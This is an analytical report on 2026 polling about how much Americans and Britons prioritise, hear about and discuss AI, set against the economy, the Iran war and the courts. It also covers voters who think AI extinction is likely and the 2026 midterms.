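A larger share of people chose AI when it was on a list, but still only 5%, and the category covered all technology. Slightly more, 8%, thought the government was concentrating on technology and AI. The increase from 2% to 3% in Ipsos's polling is small enough to be chance. In August, only five of Ipsos's 995 respondents named AI or technology as the single most important issue.

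Adults aged 18 to 24 and people who intended to vote Green were the most likely to choose AI in YouGov's poll, at 10% each. Among those who intended to vote for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, 1% chose it. Even in the 18 to 24 group, seven times as many people chose the cost of living as chose AI.

These counts may miss people who worry about AI's effects without mentioning AI. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British voters, argues that people encounter AI through prices, hiring and health appointments without necessarily calling it AI. It found that 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share of adults who told ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of AI could be part of the reason, but the ONS figures don't separate it from the many other reasons people worry about employment.

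Gallup has the widest evidence. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), it asked people in 107 countries and areas about their country's most important problem. Economic issues led in 71 of them and were named by a median of 23% of people, followed by work (10%), politics and government (8%) and safety (7%). Technology was not among these leading themes, though someone who blamed AI for a lack of work might be counted under work. Safety usually ranked first in countries at war or recovering from one, while distrust of institutions pushed politics up the list in richer, more stable countries.

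In Public First's poll, by contrast, just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. But Public First asked about the next five years, whereas Gallup and the British pollsters asked about problems facing the country now. People in Nigeria or Britain who can't afford food today may well expect AI to be a major concern in 2031.

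## How does AI rank against the economy, wars and the courts?

AI ranks below the economy and the war in Iran, both when Americans name issues themselves and when they rate issues one at a time. It also ranks below the courts when people name the country's problems. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. About 1% of Americans name technology as the most important problem, 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, and 35% of adults count AI among the most important issues for their vote. All three figures come from the six months before the November 2026 congressional midterms.

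### Problems people name themselves

Every month Gallup telephones a random sample of adults and asks the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The table shows selected results from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for March to September 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, just before the first of these polls.

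| Problem named | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 28% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| High cost of living | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Economy in general | 15% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Immigration | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
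| Courts and laws | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Computers and technology | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | 1% |

Gallup has no separate category for AI. It counts answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology", which can also include complaints about smartphones or social media, so the share who named AI itself may be even smaller. Hardly anyone mentions AI even though people can name more than one problem. Someone who says "prices, and also AI" counts in both categories, which is why the September answers add up to 133%.

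The category was just as small the previous winter, when Gallup (2026) recorded 1% for technology in December 2025 and less than 0.5% in November, January and February. Over the 11 months from November 2025 to September 2026, technology reached 1% four times and stayed below 0.5% seven times. Allowing for rounding, the average was below 0.9%.

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a 1% result represents 12 people. The formula for a simple random sample gives that result a margin of error of 0.6 points, but weighting makes the margin larger. For example, Gallup interviewed 205 adults under 35 and weighted them to count as 311, so each of their answers counted about one and a half times on average. Gallup's stated margin for the whole sample is 4 points, about 1.4 times what the formula gives. Applying the same adjustment to a 1% result gives a margin of about 0.8 points. For shares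 this close to zero, a range that extends further above the result than below it is more realistic, in this case from about 0.5% to just over 2%.

A single person's answer can also move technology from "less than 0.5%" to 1%, since five people out of 1,200 are 0.4% and six are 0.5%, which rounds up to 1%. The rise between July and August therefore means little by itself. August and September were the first two months in a row at 1% in this period, which could be the start of a rise or chance.

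Some people may have AI in mind without mentioning it. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator might say "jobs", and Gallup would count her under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September, so even if AI had prompted all of those answers, adding them to the answers that named AI would have brought the total to about 2%. More concern about AI could be hidden in answers about prices. Someone who blames data centres for her electricity bill might say "the cost of living", and Gallup would count her in the same 13% as people worried about groceries.

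An issue can matter in elections even if only 1% of people name it in Gallup's poll. In September, technology was tied with 15 other categories, including unemployment, crime, education, the environment and abortion, and American parties have fought elections over all of those. Gallup asks for the most important problem, and most issues that influence some votes aren't the top problem for many people.

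In Gallup's February poll on the country's top problem, only 29% of adults gave the most common answer, the government and political leadership, according to FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*.

### How wars and courts compare

A war that the country is fighting can also get a small share of answers. In Gallup's February poll, which ended before the attack on Iran, less than 0.5% of respondents named war in the Middle East. That rose to 5% in March and peaked at 8% in April. In April, 5% named war in general. Some may have given both answers, so at most about 13% named a war that month. War in the Middle East fell to 3% by July and rose to 7% in September.

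Larger events have moved the answers much further. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism, compared with less than 1% in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). The share naming any economic problem fell from 39% in September 2001 to 20% in October, although the economy had hardly improved. That share reached 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and fell to 9% at several points during the pandemic. People have a limited number of problems in mind when an interviewer calls, and a new one tends to replace others.

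Nothing about AI had produced a similar jump by September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The Iran war passed AI within about two weeks of starting.

Between November 2025 and September 2026, 2% to 6% of respondents named the courts or laws, with the peak in February. Gallup's category covers the whole judicial system and laws in general, so the share who had the Supreme Court in mind can't be larger and is probably smaller. In September the courts led technology by 2 points, or about 24 people, which is only slightly more than chance could produce in one poll. But the courts led in all 11 months, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

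People also differ in how much they care about wars, the courts and immigration. In July, 24% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats named immigration, while 38% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans named the government. An issue can reach 10% nationally because one party's supporters care about it intensely, even if few of the other party's do.

### What voters want candidates to discuss

Gallup asks about problems facing the country, and people may not think of a technology they use every day as one. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) avoids this drawback with an open question that asked 1,793 adults which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates in their district talk about.

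Only 2% of respondents, or about 36 people, answered technology or AI, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points before weighting. Crime and social issues also got 2% each, while education and the environment got 1% each. The economy led with 27%, and about half of those people mentioned the cost of living, wages or affordability. Immigration got 7%, as did government ethics and reform. Foreign policy, healthcare and President Trump got 4% each, and voting rights and election integrity got 3%.

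Twenty-seven percent of the sample gave no answer or said they didn't know. Leaving them out raises AI's share to about 3% and the economy's to 37%. Pew also accepted only one issue from each person, while Gallup's 1% includes second and third answers, so Pew's 2% is somewhat more impressive.

Technology seems to be a newer topic in these answers. When Pew asked registered voters much the same question by telephone in June 2018, its results did not list technology, though they included a dozen topics that only 1% had named. Immigration led with 19%.

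In the same survey, Pew tested how a list changes the answers. It gave the other half of its sample, 1,761 people, the same question with five issues to choose from, none of them AI, and a space to write in another.

| Issue | Named in an open question | Chosen from a list of five |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
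| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

Every issue on the list drew a larger share of answers than it had in the open question, though foreign policy rose only slightly. Healthcare and education gained most in relative terms, each rising to about five times its open share. Most people who had no answer to the open question evidently chose one from the list. Only 8% used the write-in space, and Pew sorted 3% of the sample into "something else", which must include anyone who wrote in AI. The closed results alone don't show that AI had drawn as many answers as crime in the open question.

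Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest share among the 12 policy areas Pew asked about. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit. On AI, 23% agreed with Republicans and 22% with Democrats. The question doesn't measure how much people care about AI.

### A war in voters' own words

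The Iran war did much better in another series of open-ended polls. Napolitan News Service, run by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, regularly asks voters to name the most important political issue in their own words, and software built on Google's Gemini model sorts the replies. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported on 20 April that a category combining Iran, foreign policy and war led in both parties, with 33% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats, ahead of the economy at 25% in each.

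By 27 April, a week later, Democrats now put the economy ahead of the Iran war, by 29% to 22%, while Republicans still put the war narrowly ahead, by 32% to 30% (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports that by 4 May the economy was the most important issue for voters overall, after the war had dominated for several weeks. AI was not among the leading answers in either party in the April releases.

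Gallup's figure for war in the Middle East in April was 8%, about a quarter of Napolitan's. Part of the difference comes from how the two pollsters group answers. Gallup counts specific wars, war in general, foreign policy and international problems separately, but even added together they reach at most 15%, about half of Napolitan's figure. The rest may come from the wording of the questions. Napolitan asks about the biggest "political issue right now" and Gallup about the country's most important problem, so someone who names a war to Napolitan may name the country's leadership to Gallup. Napolitan also surveys voters, while Gallup surveys all adults.

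How answers are grouped can decide which issue ranks first. The Daily Signal's *What's connecting with voters right now?* cites a Napolitan poll in which 15% of voters named foreign policy and 14% named Iran, and adds the two together to suggest that the war might be competing with the economy. The combined 29% would fall within the 25% to 30% that the economy got in the April releases, while either answer alone would be well behind.

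A pollster who grouped AI in the same way with data centres, electricity prices, social media and job losses to automation would report a larger figure than one who counted only people who said "AI". None of these open polls used such a category. In Gallup's poll, even a broad category would probably have stayed small, since energy and jobs together came to less than 2% in September, but it might have included some of the people who complained about prices.

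### Choosing from a list

More people pick AI as a top issue from a list than name it in answer to an open question. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 6% put AI among their top two issues. The simple margin of error is 0.8 points, so this is clearly above the 1% or 2% who name AI in open questions.

Some of the increase comes from letting voters choose two issues. If everyone used both choices, the 6% of voters who chose AI would account for 3% of all choices. Technology made up less than 1% of all answers in Gallup's September poll and 2% in Pew's, or 3% without the people who had no answer. By this measure, being on the list helped AI a little, but far less than it helped healthcare and education in Pew's experiment. The comparison is rough, because The Argument surveyed voters and asked a different question. Still, if large numbers of Americans ranked AI near the top but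 didn't think of it on the telephone, many more should have chosen it from a list. A list made a similarly small difference in Britain.

Few American pollsters have included AI in a list of competing issues. Punchbowl News did in *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff published at the start of May. It asked which three issues would matter most to Americans when they voted in November.

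| Issue | All staff | Democratic staff | Republican staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| The economy | 74% | 68% | 80% |
| Healthcare | 37% | 55% | 20% |
| National security and foreign policy | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| Immigration | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Tariffs and trade | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| Energy | 14% | 8% | 19% |
| Crime and public safety | 9% | 2% | 6% |
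| AI and data centres | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Voting rights and democracy | 5% | 7% | 4% |

These are guesses about voters, so the 6% for AI is not comparable with The Argument's 6%, even though the numbers match. It means that about one in 17 senior staffers expected AI to be among the three most important issues. (The published figures for crime can't all be right, because the total is higher than the figure for either party.)

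The staffers expected voters to care less about democracy than about AI, energy or tariffs. Five months later, voters who rated issues one at a time gave a very different answer about democracy.

### Rating issues one at a time

In late September and early October 2026, Pew asked 3,917 registered voters how important each of several issues was to their vote for Congress. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) report that 84% called the economy very important. The share was 73% for the future of democracy, 68% for healthcare, 62% for education, 59% for immigration and 57% for foreign policy. AI is not among the issues the report lists as very important to a majority.

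Democracy is the item closest to the courts, although people can worry about it for many reasons unrelated to judges. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, notes that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters rated democracy very important. Yet only 3% of adults named elections or democracy in Gallup's September poll, so people evidently rate an issue as important more readily than they think of it first.

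In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 29-point gap between AI and the war is far larger than the poll's 3.9-point margin of error. The five shares add up to 337%, so respondents must have been able to choose several issues.

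Pew and AP-NORC got almost identical results on the two issues for which both have figures, the economy (84% and 85%) and healthcare (68% and 69%). It is therefore reasonable to compare AP-NORC's 35% for AI with Pew's other ratings, even though Pew surveyed registered voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults. AI would be 22 points behind foreign policy, the lowest-rated of the six issues above.

| Issue | Named as a problem, Gallup, September | Named as the one topic for candidates, Pew Research Center, July | Important to their vote, October |
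|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 31% | 27% | 84% (Pew), 85% (AP-NORC) |
| Elections and democracy | 3% | 4% | 73% (Pew) |
| Healthcare | 3% | 4% | 68% (Pew), 69% (AP-NORC) |
| Iran war | 7% | No separate category | 64% (AP-NORC) |
| Education | 1% | 1% | 62% (Pew) |
| Immigration | 10% | 7% | 59% (Pew) |
| AI or technology | 1% | 2% | 35% (AP-NORC) |

The share rises from 1% to 35% when people rate each issue separately, but other issues gain even more. Education is named by as few people as technology, yet 62% of voters call it very important, 27 points more than for AI. So the change of format can't by itself explain AI's low position.

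Issues also rank differently in the two formats in the table. More people named immigration than any other non-economic issue in the table, but it has a lower rating than education or healthcare. Pew's ratings, 72% among Republicans and 53% among Democrats, suggest that immigration matters a great deal to some voters and much less to others. Most people think education is important, but hardly anyone thinks it is the country's main problem.

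Gallup's October ratings covered data-centre construction rather than AI in general. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. According to EconoTimes, 47% rated the situation in Iran "extremely important", the highest answer, and 30% gave that rating to data-centre construction. Gallup's figures are lower than AP-NORC's partly because they include only the highest answer, so the 30% doesn't show that data centres matter less to voters than AI, which had 35% in AP-NORC's poll. Relative to the war, data centres rated slightly higher than AI in general. Their share was about 64% of the war's in Gallup's poll, compared with 55% for AI in AP-NORC's.

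People can oppose data centres without considering the issue extremely important to their vote. In September, Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. If the two samples are comparable, at most about four in ten opponents could have called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, and the share is lower if some supporters did too.

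Pew found similar feelings about politicians who support data centres. According to Kiley and colleagues, 61% of voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked such officials, compared with 44% of Republicans. Another 14% of Republicans liked them. A voter who dislikes a candidate's position on data centres can still vote for the candidate because of taxes.

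### When AI is the only subject

The highest figures come from questions about AI alone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults considered guardrails on AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In AP-NORC's poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Together, the polls suggest that at least 56% of adults want guardrails on AI but don't count it among those issues. The exact number is uncertain because the polls were two weeks apart and used different samples, but the gap is too large for any plausible error to remove.

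AP-NORC's results show a similar contrast. When AP-NORC put AI, the cost of living and the war with Iran in the same set of ratings, AI came 49 points behind the cost of living and 29 behind the war. Figures from separate questions could suggest that Americans care as much about controlling AI as about the cost of living, and more than about the war. In an earlier AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of the highest priorities for the next Congress, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war.

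Marlene, the invented respondent who named groceries and then the war, could contribute to all of these results. She tells Quinnipiac that guardrails are important because they seem plainly sensible. She tells AP-NORC that AI matters to her vote, along with prices, healthcare and Iran. When The Argument lets her choose two issues, she picks prices and the war, and when Gallup calls, she doesn't think of AI.

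### What each format can measure

Ratings show how many people consider an issue relevant at all, which an open-ended question can't do for issues outside the top few. They can also compare less prominent issues. Technology, education and crime are tied at 1% in Gallup's September poll, but a rating can show that education matters to many more voters than AI does.

But importance ratings respond weakly to events. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) reports 13 rounds of ratings from January 2025 to April 2026, in which 75% to 85% of voters called the economy very important. Over the same months, the share naming an economic problem in Gallup's open-ended question ranged from 24% to 39%. Gallup's highest figure was more than 1.5 times its lowest, while the highest figure in the ratings was only about 1.1 times the lowest.

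The start of the Iran war gives an even clearer comparison. Two days before the attack, Napolitan finished a survey in which 68% of voters called national security very important. The figure was 64% a month into the war and 65% at the end of April. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so those changes could be chance, but there was no sign of a rise. In Gallup's poll, war in the Middle East went from almost nothing to 8%. National security is a broader subject than one war, and its rating had less room to rise because many voters already considered it very important. This is a general weakness of ratings, because people who already call an issue very important can't give a higher answer when it becomes urgent.

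Ratings also depend partly on how engaged people are with politics. Saad reports that in October 2026, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Kiley and colleagues report that Democratic voters were also more motivated to vote. Motivated voters may mark many issues as important, so a rise in AI's rating could come from a general rise in political interest before an election. Comparing AI with other issues in the same poll is safer than following its percentage alone.

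Open-ended questions are best for detecting when an issue becomes urgent enough to displace others, as terrorism did in 2001. But a monthly poll that uses them can miss a slow increase in an issue that few people name. Pollsters could find such an increase by combining a year of interviews or by reporting mentions of AI separately from other complaints about technology.

A forced choice from a list is the most direct way to measure which issues people put ahead of AI and which they put behind it. The list has to include AI, and the result also depends on the other issues offered. If a poll lists prices, inflation and the economy separately, people with money worries have three ways to use up their picks. Pew's July experiment asked random halves of one sample the same question, which is nearly everything needed to measure how much a list changes AI's position, but it offered only five issues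 and left AI out.

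## Do people hear and talk about AI as much as about wars and court cases?

Americans hear less about AI than about a war their country is fighting, but probably more than about the Supreme Court in an ordinary month. No known survey compares how much they talk about AI with how much they talk about wars or court cases. The available evidence comes from questions about what people have heard and which news they follow, and pollsters rarely include AI in the same set of questions as a war or a trial.

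### Conversation

Pollsters seldom ask people what they talk about, and surveys on AI rarely cover behaviour. Pollsters do not seem to have measured even how often Americans discuss AI with friends, family or colleagues.

The closest polling is about whether people expected to discuss politics in general at Thanksgiving. *This Thanksgiving, Americans are more worried about the bill than their uncle’s* (Radcliffe, Marriner and Burton, 2026) cites a Marist poll from 10–11 November in which 60% thought politics was very or somewhat likely to come up at their Thanksgiving dinner. *This Thanksgiving won't be stuffed with politics, Americans say* (Lotz, 2026), published the same day, reports a YouGov poll with the opposite result. YouGov's figures cover only adults who were celebrating the holiday, but that should, if anything, have raised the share expecting politics, so it doesn't help explain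 the disagreement.

Two pollsters disagree on what most people expect at Thanksgiving dinner, so a single figure for talk about AI would need repeating before anyone relied on it. The Thanksgiving polls also don't set an upper or lower limit on talk about AI, because some of it is political, such as a family argument about data centres, and some is not, such as showing an aunt how to plan a holiday with a chatbot.

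### What people have heard

Two polls come closest to a like-for-like comparison because both let people answer "a lot", "a little" or "nothing at all". Pew Research Center asks how much people have heard or read about AI, and the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asks the same about events in the news. Both use online panels recruited at random. Marquette questioned 982 adults on 8–16 April 2026, just after a ceasefire in the Iran war. In the table, the two figures on AI are from Pew and the rest are from Marquette.

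| Subject | When asked | Heard or read "a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| New tariffs of April 2025 | 2025 | 81% |
| Iran war | April 2026 | 76% |
| Fatal shooting of Renee Good by an immigration officer in Minneapolis | January 2026 | 76% |
| US air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 | July 2025 | 63% |
| Iran's limits on oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz | April 2026 | 60% |
| Artemis II mission around the moon | April 2026 | 56% |
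| AI in general | February 2026 | 48% |
| Rescue of two US airmen in Iran | April 2026 | 45% |
| AI chatbots | February 2026 | 44% |
| The Supreme Court, in the last month | April 2026 | 26% |
| Jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube | April 2026 | 18% |

AI was 28 points behind the Iran war. It also trailed a ten-day trip around the moon and was roughly level with the rescue of two airmen. Independents pay less attention to politics than supporters of either party, and only 33% told Marist they were eager to talk about politics at Thanksgiving. Yet 51% of independents had heard a lot about the Iran war, slightly more than the share of all adults who had heard a lot about AI.

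The comparison overstates how much people hear about AI relative to events in the news, because Pew's question has no time limit, while nearly all of Marquette's questions about events concern something from the previous few weeks. Marlene, the invented respondent, had heard little about AI in the past week, but she could truthfully tell Pew "a lot", thinking of everything since ChatGPT came out.

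The Supreme Court's 26% comes from the same April interviews, published in Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll April 8* (2026). The question covered "the last month only", which leaves out the Court's 20 February decision to strike down most of President Trump's tariffs. Interest in that ruling was high enough for YouGov (2026) to ask 1,931 adults about it the same day. So the 26% is better read as the Court's level between big rulings than as a peak. AI's 48% would be lower if Pew also asked about the last month only, but a 22-point drop to the Court's level seems unlikely, though no poll has tested this.

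The verdicts against Meta and YouTube show how little notice a court case can get. Two juries held the companies liable for harm to young users of their apps, an issue most American parents would presumably consider relevant to them. Only 18% of respondents had heard a lot about the verdicts, while 53% had heard a little and 29% nothing. The trials of Donald Trump, who was already the best-known person in the country, and *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, may have received more attention. The Marquette release has no figures for attention to either, or to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

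People also judge for themselves whether they have "heard a lot" about AI, and they don't always recognise it when they come across it. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 28% of US adults correctly said that Netflix or Amazon recommendations use AI. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, a quarter of respondents thought AI simply meant robots. Chatbots have probably made AI easier to recognise since then, so awareness may have risen partly because people now apply the name to things they had already heard about.

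The results also depend on who is surveyed. In a 2022 survey by Gillespie and colleagues, also in the review, over 90% of respondents in India had heard, read or seen something about AI. That is about twice the share in Pew's in-person interviews three years later, presumably because the earlier survey missed many Indians who are rarely online.

### Following the news

Hearing about a story takes no effort, so some pollsters ask how closely people follow it. Napolitan News Service's *Iran Becomes Most Followed Story in Years Amidst Chaos, Disapproval at 57%* (2026) reports that 40% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed on 18–19 March were following the attacks on Iran very closely. The highest figure for any earlier story in Trump's second term was 37%, for the events in Minneapolis. The figure for the release of the Epstein files, government records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, was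 27%.

The share of people who followed the war very closely was only about half the share who told Marquette they had heard a lot about it. The two polls were a month apart and covered different groups, but the gap is large enough to matter when interpreting the AI figure. Some of the 48% who have heard a lot about AI must have heard about it from headlines, advertisements and colleagues without following it at all. The number who do follow it is unknown, because Napolitan gives no figure for AI.

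The measure can also change a lot within days. Napolitan News Service's *Dip in Iran War Interest* (2026) had found only 27% following the war very closely a few days earlier, down from 34% four days before that. The pollster wondered whether the dip was a fluke. If all three polls had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce the later 13-point rise, so either voters' interest changed very quickly or the samples differed in ways that the margin of error doesn't cover. At 27%, the Iran war only ties with the Epstein files.

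AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* asked 1,036 adults in late July and early August how closely they paid attention to information about 12 topics. The table shows the share who said extremely or very closely for seven of those topics, alongside the results from two years earlier.

| Topic | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 63% | 60% |
| Health care | 47% | 46% |
| Elections and politics | 52% | 41% |
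| US involvement overseas | 36% | 40% |
| Jobs and unemployment | 39% | 33% |
| Foreign affairs | 30% | 30% |
| Abortion | 41% | 24% |

Neither AI nor the courts was among the 12 topics, but the survey included AI as a source of information about the government. The share of adults who said they used a chatbot for this at least once a day rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, while 51% said they never did.

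Attention to foreign policy changed surprisingly little for a period that included a war. Attention to US involvement overseas rose by 4 points, which could be chance, and attention to foreign affairs didn't change. The ceasefire was almost four months old by the time of the survey, so attention may have risen and fallen again. It's also possible that people answer a question about a broad topic according to the kind of person they think they are, whatever is in the news. A question about AI, which is also a broad topic, would have the same weakness.

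### Peaks and slow rises

News about a war or a ruling usually arrives all at once and then fades, but polls show only part of this pattern. In July 2025, 63% had heard a lot about the previous month's air strikes on Iran, and the full war raised the figure to 76% nine months later. Pollsters tend to ask about an event while it is fresh and then drop the question, so their polls don't show how attention declines after the peak.

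Abortion is the exception. The share of people paying close attention to it fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2026, the largest change for any of AP-NORC's 12 topics. The 2024 survey took place two years after *Dobbs*, so it probably missed the peak in attention. It also took place during a presidential campaign, and attention to elections and politics fell by 11 points over the same two years. Some of the drop for abortion may therefore reflect the end of the campaign rather than declining interest in the ruling.

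The trend for AI looks quite different. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026. The share who had heard at least a little rose from 85% to 96%. Awareness was growing even before ChatGPT. In five rich countries, including the United States, the share who had heard or read about AI rose from 62% in 2020 to 78% in 2022, according to Gillespie and colleagues, as cited by Dreksler and colleagues.

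Young people account for much of the American rise. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose from a third in 2022 to 62% in 2025. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose by 13 points.

Some of the apparent contrast between steadily rising attention to AI and spikes in attention to wars comes from the wording of Pew's question. It asks how much people have heard about AI without setting a time limit. What people have heard adds up, so the answers will tend to rise for almost any subject that stays in the news. If Pew had asked every year since 2022 how much Americans had heard about Iran, the answers would probably have risen too, and they wouldn't have shown the weeks when hardly anyone was thinking about it.

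Pew also asks only about once a year. Attention to AI could have jumped for a few weeks after the extinction statement in 2023, or after the warnings from AI company leaders in September 2026, and dropped back before the next survey, and Pew's five data points would still show a smooth line. The polls suggest that people have steadily become more familiar with AI, but they can't show whether day-to-day attention has risen steadily, come in bursts or stopped growing.

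The latest rise, from 47% to 48%, could be chance, and it may be the first sign of levelling off. Pew removed a short introduction from the question in 2026, which might have slightly raised or lowered the result. The war in Iran can't have drawn respondents' attention away from AI, because it began five days after the survey ended.

### Chatbots or catastrophe?

Most measures of attention to AI count both people who have heard that it could end humanity and people who have heard that it is good at writing cover letters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans for the first time which technology comes to mind when they think of AI, and sorted the answers.

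| First thing that comes to mind | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, in general or by name | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

Chatbots came up more than twice as often as science fiction and negative views combined. Some of the science fiction people mentioned was about dangerous machines, such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but a robot can also be harmless, like a vacuum cleaner. The question asked for a technology, which invites people to name a product. Someone who mostly hears about AI taking jobs would still have to answer with something like "ChatGPT", or ignore the question and mention job losses. The 4% is therefore a minimum for the share of people who think of AI's harms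 first.

Awareness of chatbots has also grown faster than awareness of AI in general. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose by 16 points, from 28% to 44%, while the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 8 points. This suggests that much of what people have newly heard is about tools they can use, but news about chatbots also includes lawsuits over suicides.

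Many Americans also encounter AI directly. In April, 61% told the Marquette Law School Poll that they had used an AI app in the past month, a larger share than had heard a lot about AI in Pew's survey. Pew found that 36% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Asking people what they have heard about AI therefore leaves out a large part of their contact with it. The same question covers most of their contact with the Iran war, which most Americans know only through the news, petrol prices and other people.

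### Searches, articles and posts

Daily counts of web searches, news articles and social media posts could fill some of these gaps, because they would show a burst of attention that lasted only a week. No known count compares AI with these wars and court cases, and any such count would need careful interpretation.

Search data mixes interest in AI as a public issue with use of AI products. Someone who searches for "Iran ceasefire" wants news, but someone who searches for "ChatGPT" usually wants to open it. Searches for "ChatGPT" could therefore rise for years while interest in AI as an issue stayed flat. Searches for "AI extinction" or "AI jobs" would be a better measure of concern about AI's effects, though they would miss people who learned about those effects from television.

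Article counts measure what journalists produce, which many people never see. In AP-NORC's survey, 19% of adults got information about the government from national newspapers at least once a day, compared with 35% from the national television networks and 42% from social media. A count of newspaper articles could therefore show heavy coverage of AI that most people had missed. Counting every article that mentions AI would also include phone reviews and reports of company results.

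Social media posts record what people actually say, but the people who write them aren't typical of the public. Only 20% of adults told the Marquette Law School Poll that they had used X, formerly Twitter, in the past week, and many users read without posting. Among adults under 30, 33% had used it, compared with 16% of those 60 and over. Since young adults have also heard the most about AI, a count of posts on X would probably exaggerate how much the whole country discusses it. Counts of posts also leave out spoken conversations, whether about AI or the price of petrol.

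## Why do so few worried voters put AI first, and did AI affect the 2026 elections?

Voters who think AI will probably drive humanity extinct are hardly more likely than others to rank AI among their top issues. The danger probably feels remote to many of them, and some don't seem firmly convinced of it. AI probably did not decide who won Congress in November 2026, although voters rejected data centres in nearly every place that put them on the ballot.

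### Two groups with almost the same priorities

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI.

If 27% of respondents called extinction likely, and 25% called it likely but did not list AI, then about 2% called it likely and listed AI. Since 6% listed AI in total, the other 4% must have come from the 73% who didn't call extinction likely.

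| Voters | Share of the sample | Share of the group listing AI among their top two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI is likely | 27% (about 812 people) | 7% (about 60 people) |
| Everyone else | 73% (about 2,196 people) | 5% (about 120 people) |

The published percentages are whole numbers, so the 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3. At 1 point, 4% of those who think extinction likely listed AI, a smaller share than among everyone else. At 3 points, 11% did, at least twice the share among everyone else. Even if the rounded figures were exact, the gap between 7% and 5% would about equal its margin of error, roughly 2 points before weighting. The poll therefore gives no clear sign that thinking extinction likely makes a voter more likely to prioritise AI.

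The poll's headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". Each voter could list only two issues, so someone who cares about AI but ranks it third would not have listed it. Still, people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have an obvious reason to rank it above taxes, and very few of them do.

About two thirds of the voters who listed AI did not think extinction was likely, though because of rounding the true share could be anywhere from a little under half to about 85%. Some of them may have been thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills, and a few may be enthusiastic about AI.

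### Five explanations

Each of the common explanations for the gap between worry and priority predicts something that polls can check.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The harm feels distant | People act on AI's effects close to home sooner than on its effects on humanity |
| Other problems compete for a few places | AI does much better when people can choose many issues |
| The parties offer no clear choice | Dangers on which the parties plainly differ rank much higher |
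| People feel powerless | Worried people see little point in regulation |
| The belief is loosely held | People who call extinction likely have much the same priorities as everyone else |

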